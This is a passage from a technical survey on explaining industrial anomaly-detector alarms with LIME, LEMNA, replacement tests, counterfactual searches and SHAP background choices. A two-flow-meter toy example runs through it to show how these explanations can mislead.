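The user must also choose the distance $D$. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes using dynamic time warping, which ignores shifts in time when it compares two series. This suits a classifier that should recognise a pattern whenever it occurs, but it is risky for a detector when the fault is a late response.

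### The flow meters with small noise

In the example, meter 1 is healthy and reads 3, meter 2 is stuck at 1, and the score is $(x_1-x_2)^2=4$. Four altered readings are enough to find the slopes.

| Change | Input to the detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 up by 0.1 | (3.1, 1) | 4.41 |
| Meter 1 down by 0.1 | (2.9, 1) | 3.61 |
| Meter 2 up by 0.1 | (3, 1.1) | 3.61 |
| Meter 2 down by 0.1 | (3, 0.9) | 4.41 |

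For meter 1 the slope is $(4.41-3.61)/0.2=4$, and for meter 2 it is $(3.61-4.41)/0.2=-4$. These are the derivatives of the score, $2(x_1-x_2)$ and $-2(x_1-x_2)$.

The two meters' LIME weights are equal in size, as are their raw errors. Unlike the raw errors, the signs of the weights show that the score falls if meter 1 reads lower or meter 2 reads higher. They don't show which of the two changes would correct a false reading.

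### The flow meters switched on and off

If LIME instead switches the meters off by setting them to their mean of 0, it gets the same four inputs and scores as SHAP: 0 with both off, 9 with only meter 1 on, 1 with only meter 2 on, and 4 with both on. When all four have equal weight, each coefficient is the average score with that meter on minus the average with it off:

$$\beta_1=\frac{9+4}{2}-\frac{0+1}{2}=6,\qquad \beta_2=\frac{1+4}{2}-\frac{0+9}{2}=-2$$

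These values equal the SHAP values, so LIME also ranks the healthy meter first. The earlier slopes of 4 and −4, for the same detector and alarm, differ because they describe small changes around (3, 1), while 6 and −2 describe replacing whole readings with 0.

LIME matches SHAP here because Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with a particular set of weights and no complexity penalty. Lundberg and Lee described LIME's own weights and penalty as heuristic and derived the Shapley weights to replace them.

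With equal weights, LIME's result matches the Shapley value exactly for two inputs but generally not for more. In a group of three, a sensor can join four coalitions of the other two, counting the empty one. Equal weighting gives each coalition 1/4, while the Shapley formula gives 1/3 to the empty coalition, 1/6 to each single sensor and 1/3 to the pair. The equal-weight result is the Banzhaf value, another rule from cooperative game theory. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME approaches the Banzhaf value as the kernel gets wider, and reports that common default settings give results close to it.

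LIME's usual kernel gives more weight to samples that keep most of their real readings. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) points out that LIME, unlike SHAP, gives very little weight to samples that keep only a few. LIME's approximation therefore mostly reflects how the detector responds when a few parts of the window are missing.

### The kernel width is arbitrary

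The flow meters show how much the kernel width can matter. Let $D^2$ be the number of meters that are off. A sample with one meter off then has a weight of $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, and a sample with both off has the square of that. Without a complexity penalty, the regression gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Meter 1 (healthy) | Meter 2 (stuck) |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | −3.4 |
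| 0.5 | 3.1 | −4.9 |
| Approaching 0 | 3 | −5 |

The last row is the leave-one-out result, which is the alarm's score minus the score with only that meter off. If an operator ranks the sensors by absolute coefficient, the healthy meter comes first with a wide kernel and the stuck meter comes first with a narrow one. At a width of 1, the coefficients add up to only 1.2, so they also violate SHAP's efficiency axiom.

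The method gives the user no way to tell which row to believe. *s-LIME* (2022) notes that LIME for tabular data uses a width of 0.75 with no stated reason, and finds that other widths could change an explanation drastically. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. A sample at a distance of 1 then has a weight of about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the regression has almost nothing to fit.

Narrow kernels can still be useful. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) recovered that structure more clearly with smaller kernel widths. According to the paper, there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width when the structure is unknown, as it is for a detector in a real plant.

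### Different samples give different explanations

LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, although Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME repeatedly to explain one prediction of a random forest trained on breast-cancer data. The selected features changed from run to run, and even the top three came out in different orders. *S-LIME* attributes these changes to the random samples and adds that the lasso makes spurious selections more likely.

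The same thing can happen with the flow meters. Suppose LIME adds noise of size 1 and has only two samples besides the real reading. If they are (4, 1) and (3, 2), with scores of 9 and 1, the fitted slopes are 5 and −3, and the healthy meter ranks first. If they are (2, 1) and (3, 0), with scores of 1 and 9, the slopes are 3 and −5, and the stuck meter ranks first. With noise of 0.1, the slopes would be 4.1 and −3.9 or 3.9 and −4.1. Both pairs are much closer to the true tie, but the order still depends on which samples are drawn.

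Using more samples makes LIME's explanation more stable but requires more runs of the detector. *BayLIME* (2020) found that limiting the number of runs is the best way to speed LIME up, but that it makes the explanations less consistent. *S-LIME* warns that it is hard to know in advance how many samples are enough. An operator can at least run LIME several times on the same alarm and distrust any sensor whose rank changes between runs.

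According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), explanations for neighbouring time steps can also differ drastically, even when the model is stable. So if a new sensor moves to the top of the list during a long alarm, the fault has not necessarily spread.

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) catalogue more than 40 variants of LIME, many of them meant to make its explanations more stable. Half of the papers they reviewed had no public code, and many compared their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which variant works best.

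### Where a straight line fits badly

A linear surrogate can have the right slope at the alarm and still be inaccurate a short distance away. To end the alarm in the example, the score must fall from 4 to the threshold of 1. With a slope of 4, the surrogate predicts that lowering meter 1 by 0.75 would be enough. But the detector's score falls more slowly as the two readings converge, so it is still 1.56 at (2.25, 1). Meter 1 would have to fall by 1 to reach the threshold.

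The on/off surrogate fits worse. It has an intercept of 1.5, so it gives the alarm a score of 5.5 instead of 4. For meter 2 alone it predicts −0.5, but a squared error cannot be negative. Yet its $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is 0.82, which many users would find reassuring.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered samples and showing the result to the user. This check is worth doing, but as the example shows, the average fit can be good even when the error at the alarm itself is large.

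If a detector's output is bounded, the slopes also become less informative as a fault becomes more obvious, because the output levels off near its limits. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) uses detectors whose output ranges from 0 for anomalous to 1 for normal. If the toy detector's output were $e^{-(x_1-x_2)^2}$, the slopes at (3, 1) would be only about 0.07 in size, and if the meters differed by 5, they would be about $10^{-10}$.

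In Sipple and Youssef's tests on aircraft and building-ventilation faults, LIME matched technicians' diagnoses less well than SHAP did. They suggest that the slopes near an anomaly may be very small and noisy, which makes the attributions unstable. They did not test this explanation separately, and it applies less to detectors that use the squared error directly, because the slope of a squared error grows with the error.

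### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed LEMNA for security software, including recurrent networks that read a program's code byte by byte. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a more flexible one. They objected to LIME because the classifier's behaviour near an input may be too curved for a linear model to fit, and because the elements of a sequence often matter in combination. In their example, a product review contains the phrase "not worth the price", where the word "not" explains little by itself.

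LEMNA makes altered copies as LIME does, by blanking out random parts of the input. It then fits a mixture of $K$ linear models to the outputs:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}|\le S\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of model $k$ in the mixture, $\beta_k$ holds its coefficients for the $M$ inputs, and $\varepsilon_k$ is its error. Fitting alternates between assigning samples to models and refitting each model to its samples. LEMNA then takes the model that best fits the area around the point being explained and ranks the $M$ inputs by that model's coefficients.

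The constraint on the right, the fused lasso, limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring inputs, so that a run of related elements rises or falls in the ranking together. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to $10^{-4}$ for program code and to $10^4$ for PDF file features, which have no meaningful order. Taken literally, the first setting keeps all the coefficients within 0.0001 of each other, so the ranking depends on tiny differences.

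Guo and colleagues tested LIME and LEMNA on four networks that find where functions begin in program code. The surrogate's typical error was 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME and 0.01 to 0.02 for LEMNA. But they measured this error at the input being explained, where Kernel SHAP has no error by construction, so it is weak evidence of how well a surrogate fits nearby inputs.

The deletion test is stronger evidence. Blanking out the five bytes, out of 200, that LEMNA ranked highest changed the network's decision in at least 75% of cases, and LEMNA clearly beat LIME. On the PDF files, LIME did no better than choosing features at random. All of these networks were classifiers.

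Fung and colleagues applied LEMNA to industrial detectors by explaining the prediction for the sensor with the largest error, as they did with LIME. LEMNA's fused lasso needs a single list, but a window of plant data has two dimensions, unlike a string of code. If the list goes through each sensor's readings over time, the constraint smooths the coefficients over time, which makes sense for a fault that lasts several steps. If it goes through all the sensors at each time step, the constraint pulls sensors' coefficients together only because their columns are adjacent. The flow meters have only one time step, so they are neighbours in any list. In the on/off regression, forcing their coefficients to be equal changes them from 6 and −2 to 2 and 2.

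## How do counterfactuals and what-if analysis explain an alarm?

SHAP, LIME and LEMNA each return a list of weights, but an operator cannot tell from the weights which readings would have kept the score below the threshold. Counterfactual methods change the readings and run the detector again, using one of three procedures. A replacement test swaps one sensor's readings for replacement values and records the change in the anomaly score. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the window that ends the alarm. In what-if analysis, an operator proposes a change and sees the new score.

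A replacement test gives each sensor a number, as SHAP does, while a counterfactual search gives an altered window. A paper that compares "counterfactuals" with SHAP may therefore have tested only replacements.

*Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) sorts the research on time series into classification, forecasting and anomaly detection. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys counterfactual methods for classification and provides an open-source library of many of them. Some of these methods also suit an anomaly detector, because its threshold divides scores into two classes, normal and anomalous.

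### Replacing one sensor at a time

A replacement test can run in two directions. The additive test starts from a window in which every sensor has its replacement values $b$, and gives sensor $i$ its real readings back:

$$\text{add}_i=f(x_i,\,b_{-i})-f(b)$$

The subtractive test starts from the real window $x$ and takes out the readings of sensor $i$:

$$\text{sub}_i=f(x)-f(b_i,\,x_{-i})$$

Here $f$ is the anomaly score, and the subscript $-i$ means every sensor except $i$.

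For the flow meters, with readings of (3, 1), a score of 4 and replacement values of 0, the two tests give these results:

| | Additive test | Subtractive test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 (healthy) | 9 − 0 = 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 |
| Meter 2 (stuck) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 9 = −5 | −2 |

The two tests even give meter 2's effect opposite signs, because its reading of 1 creates a mismatch when meter 1 reads 0 but reduces the mismatch when meter 1 reads 3.

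Replacing meter 1's readings lowers the score to 1, just enough to end the alarm. An operator who took this as a diagnosis would send a technician to meter 1, which is healthy.

With two sensors, the average of a sensor's additive and subtractive test results equals its SHAP value. The additive test measures what the sensor adds to the empty coalition, and the subtractive test measures what it adds when the other sensor is already present. These are the only two coalitions the Shapley formula averages over in this case.

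With $n$ sensors, each of those two coalitions has a weight of $1/n$. For the 51 sensors of the SWaT water plant, the two together have about 4% of the total weight, and neither test examines the coalitions that have the other 96%. Suppose a detector gives a score of 6 when three sensors all keep their real readings and 0 in every other case. The additive test gives each sensor 0, and the subtractive test gives each 6. Averaging the two tests gives 3 per sensor, which adds up to 9 even though the score is 6. SHAP gives each sensor 2, which adds up to 6.

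The averages match SHAP for any number of sensors if the sensors interact only in pairs in the score, as they do in a sum of squared linear differences. A deep network may not have this property. Still, for 51 sensors, both tests together take only 104 runs of the detector, while Kernel SHAP commonly draws 2,150 coalitions.

Testing sensors one at a time can also miss an anomaly that disappears only when several of them change together. In *Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Trifunov, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced groups of variables. Their detector finds the stretch of time whose readings are distributed most differently from the rest of the series. They tested groups of up to half the variables, rounded up, in that stretch and attributed the anomaly to the group whose replacement lowered the anomaly score most. They drew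 replacement values that fitted the unreplaced variables and the readings just before and after the stretch, because independent random values could have broken the normal correlations and created a new anomaly.

One test of this method used six months of hourly buoy data recorded near the Bahamas during the 2012 hurricane season. One detected hurricane had a score of 371. Replacing wave height alone lowered the score to 248, replacing sea-level pressure lowered it to 333, and replacing wind speed lowered it to 350. Replacing wave height and pressure together gave 130, the lowest score for any pair. Replacing wave height and wind speed gave 183, although the paper's text names wind speed as the other contributor alongside wave height.

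In the data from ten days earlier, replacing pressure and wind speed together lowered the score most, and Trifunov and colleagues suggest that pressure may have caused the hurricane. During the storm, high waves contributed most to the score, although they are an effect of a hurricane, so even a careful replacement test can identify a symptom rather than a cause.

### The smallest change that ends the alarm

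Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual search as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. They keep the trained model fixed and look for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pulls the output towards a target $y'$, which for an alarm would be a score at or below the threshold. The second term keeps $x'$ close to the real input $x$. An optimiser finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

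For the distance, they suggest adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that input, which measures how much it usually varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This penalizes changes to a steady reading more than changes to a noisy one. Adding absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs, making them easier to read.

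Suppose the two flow meters have the same MAD. The alarm ends if their readings differ by at most 1, and many altered readings meet this condition.

| Altered readings | What changed | Score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Meter 1 down by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | Meter 2 up by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | Both by 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Meter 1 down by 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | Meter 2 up by 2, to the true flow | 0 | 2 |

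The top three rows are equally close to the alarm, and so are all the mixtures between them, such as (2.2, 1.2). The counterfactual is therefore not unique, and the one an operator sees depends on the distance measure and the optimiser. Squaring the changes before adding them would favour moving both meters by 0.5. Counting the changed sensors would rule out that answer and leave a tie between changing meter 1 and changing meter 2. If meter 1 normally varied more than meter 2, dividing each change by its meter's MAD would favour changing meter 1, even if meter 2 were the broken one.

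The true state, (3, 3), is twice as far from the alarm as the closest counterfactuals. Any change beyond the threshold adds distance, so a search tends to stop at the threshold. Even when the search changes the right sensor, it can stop well short of the true value.

Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several counterfactuals, which they find by starting the optimiser from different random points. They also warn that an input the counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have influenced the decision. An operator who sees only (2, 1) should not conclude that meter 2 works.

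The same kind of search can fool image classifiers by finding tiny changes that flip the label. The changed image looks the same to a person but seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original. In a window of 2,550 readings, a search can lower the anomaly score through many changes that no plant would produce.

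### How researchers grade counterfactuals

Researchers mostly grade counterfactuals on five properties.

| Property | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The detector calls the altered window normal | Share of counterfactuals below the threshold |
| Sparsity | Few sensors change | Share of sensors changed by more than a small tolerance (lower is better) |
| Proximity | The changes are small | Average size of the change (lower is better) |
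| Plausibility | The altered window could occur in normal operation | No agreed measure |
| Diversity | The alternatives differ from each other | Variance of the alternatives at each time step |

Plausibility is the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing what normal operation can look like. In *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022) approximated it by measuring the series' distance to a typical forecast, its smoothness and, where possible, its likelihood under a forecasting model. They note that the properties often conflict. For example, removing a spike completely may be the most plausible change, but trimming it until the alarm ends is a smaller one.

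None of the five measures uses the true fault. On the flow meters, the counterfactual (2, 1) scores the same as the true state (3, 3) on validity and sparsity, and better on proximity. The true state scores better only on plausibility, because two meters on one pipe normally agree.

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparsity alone doesn't make a counterfactual useful. Its generative model altered radar recordings of gestures and traces of handwritten letters, and the resulting counterfactuals scored highest for interpretability in a study with human participants. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the changes easier to describe by altering properties such as the scale of a movement or a band of frequencies. A user can then read that a larger movement would have changed the model's output.

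### Copying sensors from a normal window

Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, avoid invented readings by copying real ones. They built their method, CoMTE, for supercomputers, where monitoring software records hundreds of metrics on each machine. Each metric plays the part of a sensor. To explain an alarm, CoMTE takes these steps:

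1. Store the training windows that the model correctly classifies as normal.
2. Find the stored windows most similar to the alarm. Ates and colleagues call these "distractors".
3. Copy one sensor's whole series from a distractor into the alarm window, and run the model. Do this for each sensor in turn, and keep the copy that raises the probability of "normal" the most.
4. Add further sensors in the same way until the probability reaches 0.95.
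5. Repeat with the other distractors and return the result with the smallest loss.

The loss is

$$\bigl(\max(0,\,0.95-p)\bigr)^2+\lambda\max(0,\,k-3)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "normal" and $k$ is the number of copied sensors. Explanations with up to three sensors carry no penalty.

Copying every sensor would turn the alarm window into the distractor, which the model already classifies as normal, so there is always at least one set of sensors that clears the alarm. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and the greedy procedure may return more sensors than necessary. For data with many metrics, Ates and colleagues also offer a faster random search.

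In a data set with 839 metrics, CoMTE explained a deliberately created memory leak by replacing two metrics, both counts of memory allocations. One was an obvious symptom, because a leaking program allocates memory repeatedly. The other counted successful allocations of very large blocks, which a leak does not necessarily cause. This second metric led the researchers to suspect that their training data came mostly from machines whose memory was not fragmented. Most of CoMTE's explanations contained fewer than three metrics, but difficult cases needed up to ten.

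CoMTE was also tested on simple classifiers that used only five to nine known metrics. Its explanations contained only metrics that the classifier used.

For an autoencoder that had missed a network fault, Ates and colleagues ran the search in the opposite direction, to find what would have set off the alarm. Six network metrics had to show higher traffic at once. Changing the number of packets without changing the number of flits, the smaller units that make up a packet, did not change the result. They infer that the autoencoder had learned that these metrics rise and fall together. Replacing one metric at a time would not have revealed this.

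On the flow meters, CoMTE's answer depends on which normal windows are stored. The two meters have equal readings in a normal window, and the closest such window to (3, 1) is (2, 2). Copying either meter from it gives a score of 1, so the meters tie. If the closest stored window is (2.2, 2.2), copying meter 1 gives a score of 1.44 and copying meter 2 gives 0.64, so CoMTE changes meter 2, the stuck one. If it is (1.8, 1.8), the scores are reversed and CoMTE changes meter 1, the healthy one.

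Ates and colleagues say that copying guarantees realistic series because each one comes from the same system. This holds for each series alone, but Sulem and colleagues object that mixing two windows can break the correlations between sensors. For example, the altered reading (3, 2.2) combines two normal values that the meters would not show together.

### Many answers from one search

Sulem and colleagues give the user a set of counterfactuals. Their main method starts from the anomalous readings and changes them by gradient descent, with a loss that penalizes high anomaly scores, large changes and sharp jumps between time steps. It saves each altered window that passes as normal and keeps up to 100 of these at the end.

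One counterfactual variant changes the readings directly, and another blurs them over time. Both have a sparse version that learns a weight for each sensor to limit how many sensors change. For detectors without usable gradients, a separate forecasting model samples possible continuations of the series, and the program keeps those the detector classifies as normal.

They tested these variants on two detectors, NCAD and USAD, changing ten time steps per anomaly. One data set, SMD, has 38 server metrics. With USAD, the gradient methods always found a counterfactual. With NCAD, the direct variant failed for 43% of the anomalies and its sparse version for 20%. A naive method that mixed the anomaly with the last reading before it had 80% of its attempts rejected, but this rate can't be compared with the others because it is a percentage of attempts, not of anomalies.

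For SMD, the anomalous metrics were also known. With USAD, 61% of the metrics that the sparse direct variant changed were truly anomalous, but it changed only 28% of the anomalous ones. With NCAD, the figures were 20% and 33%. A counterfactual can thus end the alarm while leaving most of the anomalous metrics unchanged.

The forecasts looked the most realistic but were often far from the original readings, because the forecasting model does not take the anomaly as input. Sulem and colleagues chose their settings partly by using the test anomalies, which may make the results look better than they are. They also found good settings much harder to choose for data with many sensors.

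A diverse set of counterfactuals can still omit the one an operator needs. On the flow meters, the slopes at (3, 1) are 4 and −4, so gradient descent changes both meters by equal amounts, moving through (2.5, 1.5) towards (2, 2). Every saved version therefore changes both meters. This set would count as diverse under the variance measure, but it includes neither (2, 1) nor (3, 2), so the operator would not learn that changing one meter is enough.

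### Choosing the sensors before the search

A search that may change any sensor tends to change nearly all of them a little. Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, therefore select sensors first. They compute an error for every sensor and time step and set a cut-off at 75% of the 90th percentile of these errors. Gradient descent then changes only the sensors whose error exceeds the cut-off for more than 90% of the window. Their data come from SKAB, a test rig that pumps water in a loop, and from a truck.

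*Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, 2025) extends the idea to the SWaT and WADI test beds. Its detector learns a graph that links sensors with similar behaviour and forecasts each sensor from its own past and its neighbours'. The counterfactual search is allowed to change the two sensors with the largest normalised errors and one of their neighbours.

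| Data set | Validity, all sensors free | Validity, selected sensors | Share changed, all free | Share changed, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKAB (8 sensors) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Truck (11) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| SWaT (51) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| WADI (128) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

On SWaT, sensor selection reduced the number of changed sensors from about 39 to about 3. It also raised validity on three of the four data sets. The free search could have made any change that the restricted one made, so it must have stopped before finding some valid answers. Validity therefore measures the optimiser as well as the explanation. In the truck and SKAB tests, Srinivasan and colleagues also dropped the distance penalty when they selected sensors, so selection was not the only difference.

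The evidence that the graph helps is weak. On SWaT, two high-error sensors plus a neighbour gave a validity of 0.974, against 0.957 for three high-error sensors. On WADI, including the neighbour gave a lower validity, 0.572 against 0.590. With FuSAGNet, another graph-based detector, sensor selection reduced validity on SWaT from 0.998 to 0.138.

One of the truck faults resembles the flow-meter example. The correlation between two signals, normally 0.99, fell when one of them went flat. The counterfactual restored it to 0.93. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude, with some knowledge of the truck, that the flat signal's sensor was broken. But the selector had already picked that signal based on reconstruction errors before the counterfactual search began. The selector would pick both flow meters because their errors are equal.

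Finding a valid counterfactual also doesn't show that the alarm was justified. On SKAB, the search found one for 1,885 of 2,788 true alarms and 1,068 of 1,573 false alarms, or 68% in both cases.

An even simpler option is to use the autoencoder's reconstruction of the window as the counterfactual. These reconstructions were valid every time on the truck and SKAB data, and Srinivasan and colleagues expect them always to be valid because they resemble the training data. On WADI, however, Shi and colleagues found that their graph-based detector accepted only 0.2% of the reconstructions.

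Gradient searches can be slow. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, ran 75,000 steps. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues instead train a model in advance to produce a counterfactual in a single pass, and they report high validity on 13 benchmark data sets (*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, 2026).

### What-if analysis on a bearing

A counterfactual search may propose a change that nobody can make, or one that the operator knows is wrong. In *Explainable Anomaly Detection*, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) suggest letting the operator respond by proposing a different one. In their scenario, a generator's cooling system has failed and a circuit board is overheating. The explanation points to the heat pump, but no spare is available, so the operator asks whether running the generator at a lower load would bring the temperature back to normal.

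Cummins and colleagues built a proof of concept with PRONOSTIA, a set of recordings from bearings that ran until they failed. The model's inputs were horizontal and vertical acceleration, in windows of 2,560 time steps. The recordings have no anomaly labels, so the researchers labelled a window anomalous if its vibration was more than three standard deviations above the mean, or if only anomalous windows followed it. They trained a convolutional network on these labels and explained its alarms with CoMTE.

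The paper illustrates one counterfactual, for a window that set off the alarm. It replaces the horizontal acceleration with a series that swings between about −2 and 2. The paper suggests that a maintainer could use this to reduce horizontal stress on the bearing and so extend its life.

The counterfactuals show that the bearing should vibrate less, which is unsurprising because the labels came from a limit on vibration. The detectors were also unreliable outside the conditions they were trained on. The network trained on the first of three operating conditions found 80% of the labelled anomalies in that condition's test bearings, and a third of its alarms were false. Of the three networks trained on a single condition, two found no anomalies in the third condition's test bearing, and the other found 13%. A network trained on all three conditions flagged everything.

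Cummins and colleagues leave the user interface for later work and report no trial with operators, so the exchange in which a person proposes a change is still hypothetical. They describe the system as relatively simple and warn that parts of it may not scale to more features.

The idea is still promising because an operator can contribute knowledge that the score doesn't reflect. In the flow meter example, the operator can check the score at a range of readings for one meter while holding the other fixed.

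| Proposed reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if meter 1 read this | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Score if meter 2 read this | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The detector's score would reach 0 if meter 1 read 1 or if meter 2 read 3. An operator who knows from outside the detector that the pump is running fast can rule out the low flow and suspect meter 2.

### Editing a reading does not repair the plant

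All three procedures change only the detector's inputs, which has no effect on the plant. For example, if the true flow stays at 3 unless someone changes it, changing the detector's inputs leaves it at 3.

| Action | Readings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Edit meter 1's reading to 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Edit meter 2's reading to 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Install a new meter 1 | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Install a new meter 2 | (3, 3) | 0 |
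| Turn the flow down to 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |

Both edits end the alarm, but replacing a meter ends it only if that meter is the broken one. An operator who treated the counterfactual (1, 1) as an instruction would turn the flow down, which also ends the alarm but leaves the broken meter in place, unnoticed until the flow changes again.

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as holding every other input constant, and their method needs no knowledge of how the world works. In a plant with controllers, however, changing one reading can change others. During the SWaT attack on the tank level sensor LIT-301, the false reading made the controller run a pump. Correcting only that reading in the window would leave the pump's readings unchanged, and the detector might still flag the combination of a correct level and a wrongly running pump. If the sensor had really shown the correct level, the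 controller would have acted differently and the later readings would have changed too.

Shi and colleagues show another SWaT attack, in which the attacker set the flow sensor FIT-401 to zero and the pump P-501 switched off. Their counterfactual raises both readings, which they note fits the physical link between the two. The result resembles a repaired plant, but it doesn't show that the flow reading was false while the pump really was off. The counterfactual also changes only the data, not the pump itself. If an operator started the pump by hand, the false flow reading might make the controller switch it off again.

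Predicting the effect of a repair requires a model of the plant. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) uses causal models of industrial systems, including SWaT, to compare possible defences. It estimates that redundant control logic would have prevented 28 of 41 attacks. This kind of analysis took 2.34 seconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for detecting an anomaly. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the causal model, so a wrong link between a sensor and a pump would produce a wrong prediction about the repair.

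## What should stand in for a sensor that is taken out?

SHAP needs replacement values for every sensor outside a coalition, LIME needs them for every segment it switches off, and a replacement test needs them for one sensor at a time. A counterfactual search chooses its own new readings, but it also needs a way to keep them normal.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that the replacement values are part of what a SHAP value means, so two people who use different background data may be estimating different numbers.

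In the flow meter example, the SHAP values depend heavily on this choice. Meter 1 correctly reads 3, meter 2 is stuck at 1, and the score is $(x_1-x_2)^2=4$. If the replacement values come from a normal window in which both meters read $b$, the SHAP values are $\phi_1=6-2b$ and $\phi_2=2b-2$.

| Both meters in the replacement window | Meter 1 (healthy) | Meter 2 (stuck) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 |
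| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

All four replacement windows are normal, and the detector and the alarm are the same in every row. SHAP attributes the whole score to the stuck meter when the replacement value is the true flow of 3, but an operator who knew the true flow would not need SHAP.

### Where replacement values come from

The simplest choice is one fixed number per sensor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero and the mean among the common options. Neither is a neutral stand-in for "no reading". In raw units, a level of zero means an empty tank. If a pump is on 70% of the time, the mean of its on/off signal is 0.7, a state the pump can never be in.

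The second option is to use random training windows and average the resulting scores, as Franco de la Peña and colleagues do. This is marginal replacement, because the choice of windows ignores the remaining sensors' readings. Marginal replacement is also the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision-tree models, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

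A cruder variant draws each missing sensor's value separately, which also breaks the relations among the missing sensors. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they saw. It is a poor choice for the flow meters. If the flow has a standard deviation of 1, the average score with both meters missing is 2, so the supposedly normal starting point is already above the alarm threshold of 1.

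A third option is to search the normal data for windows that resemble the alarm and use those as the background. The closest normal window to the reading (3, 1) is (2, 2), which gives the tie in the table above.

Conditional replacement draws the missing readings anew for each coalition, from normal states that match the sensors still in place. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the required distributions are usually unknown and have to be approximated for each coalition. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same results only if the inputs are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, and the sensors in a plant rarely are.

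### States that no plant produces

Marginal replacement can combine readings that never occur together. For example, it may take meter 1's reading from one random normal moment and meter 2's from another. If the flow follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two readings differ by more than 1 about 48% of the time. Those mixtures would set off the alarm, although every reading is correct and normal.

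This problem affects any model, but it is worse for anomaly detectors. A classifier's output for an impossible input could be anything, but an anomaly detector's score will probably be high because the detector is built to flag unfamiliar combinations. When SHAP keeps meter 1's reading of 3 and sets meter 2 to 0, the score is 9, more than twice that of the real alarm. SHAP has created a bigger anomaly than the one it is supposed to explain, and it attributes this anomaly to the healthy meter.

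In an example from *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), a model refuses a loan to a 35-year-old. Kernel SHAP pairs the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant, although each age in the data belongs to exactly one life stage. It then ranks life stage as the main reason for the refusal, with a value of 0.23. When only combinations that obey the rule are allowed, life stage gets 0 and age ranks first. Both results are exact, computed over all coalitions, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

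Their method enforces known rules without estimating a full conditional distribution. Engineers know many such rules about a plant, for example that two meters on one pipe should agree. But a fault often breaks these rules. The reading (3, 1) is impossible if the meters must agree, so a method that allows only valid states excludes the reading that raised the alarm it is meant to explain.

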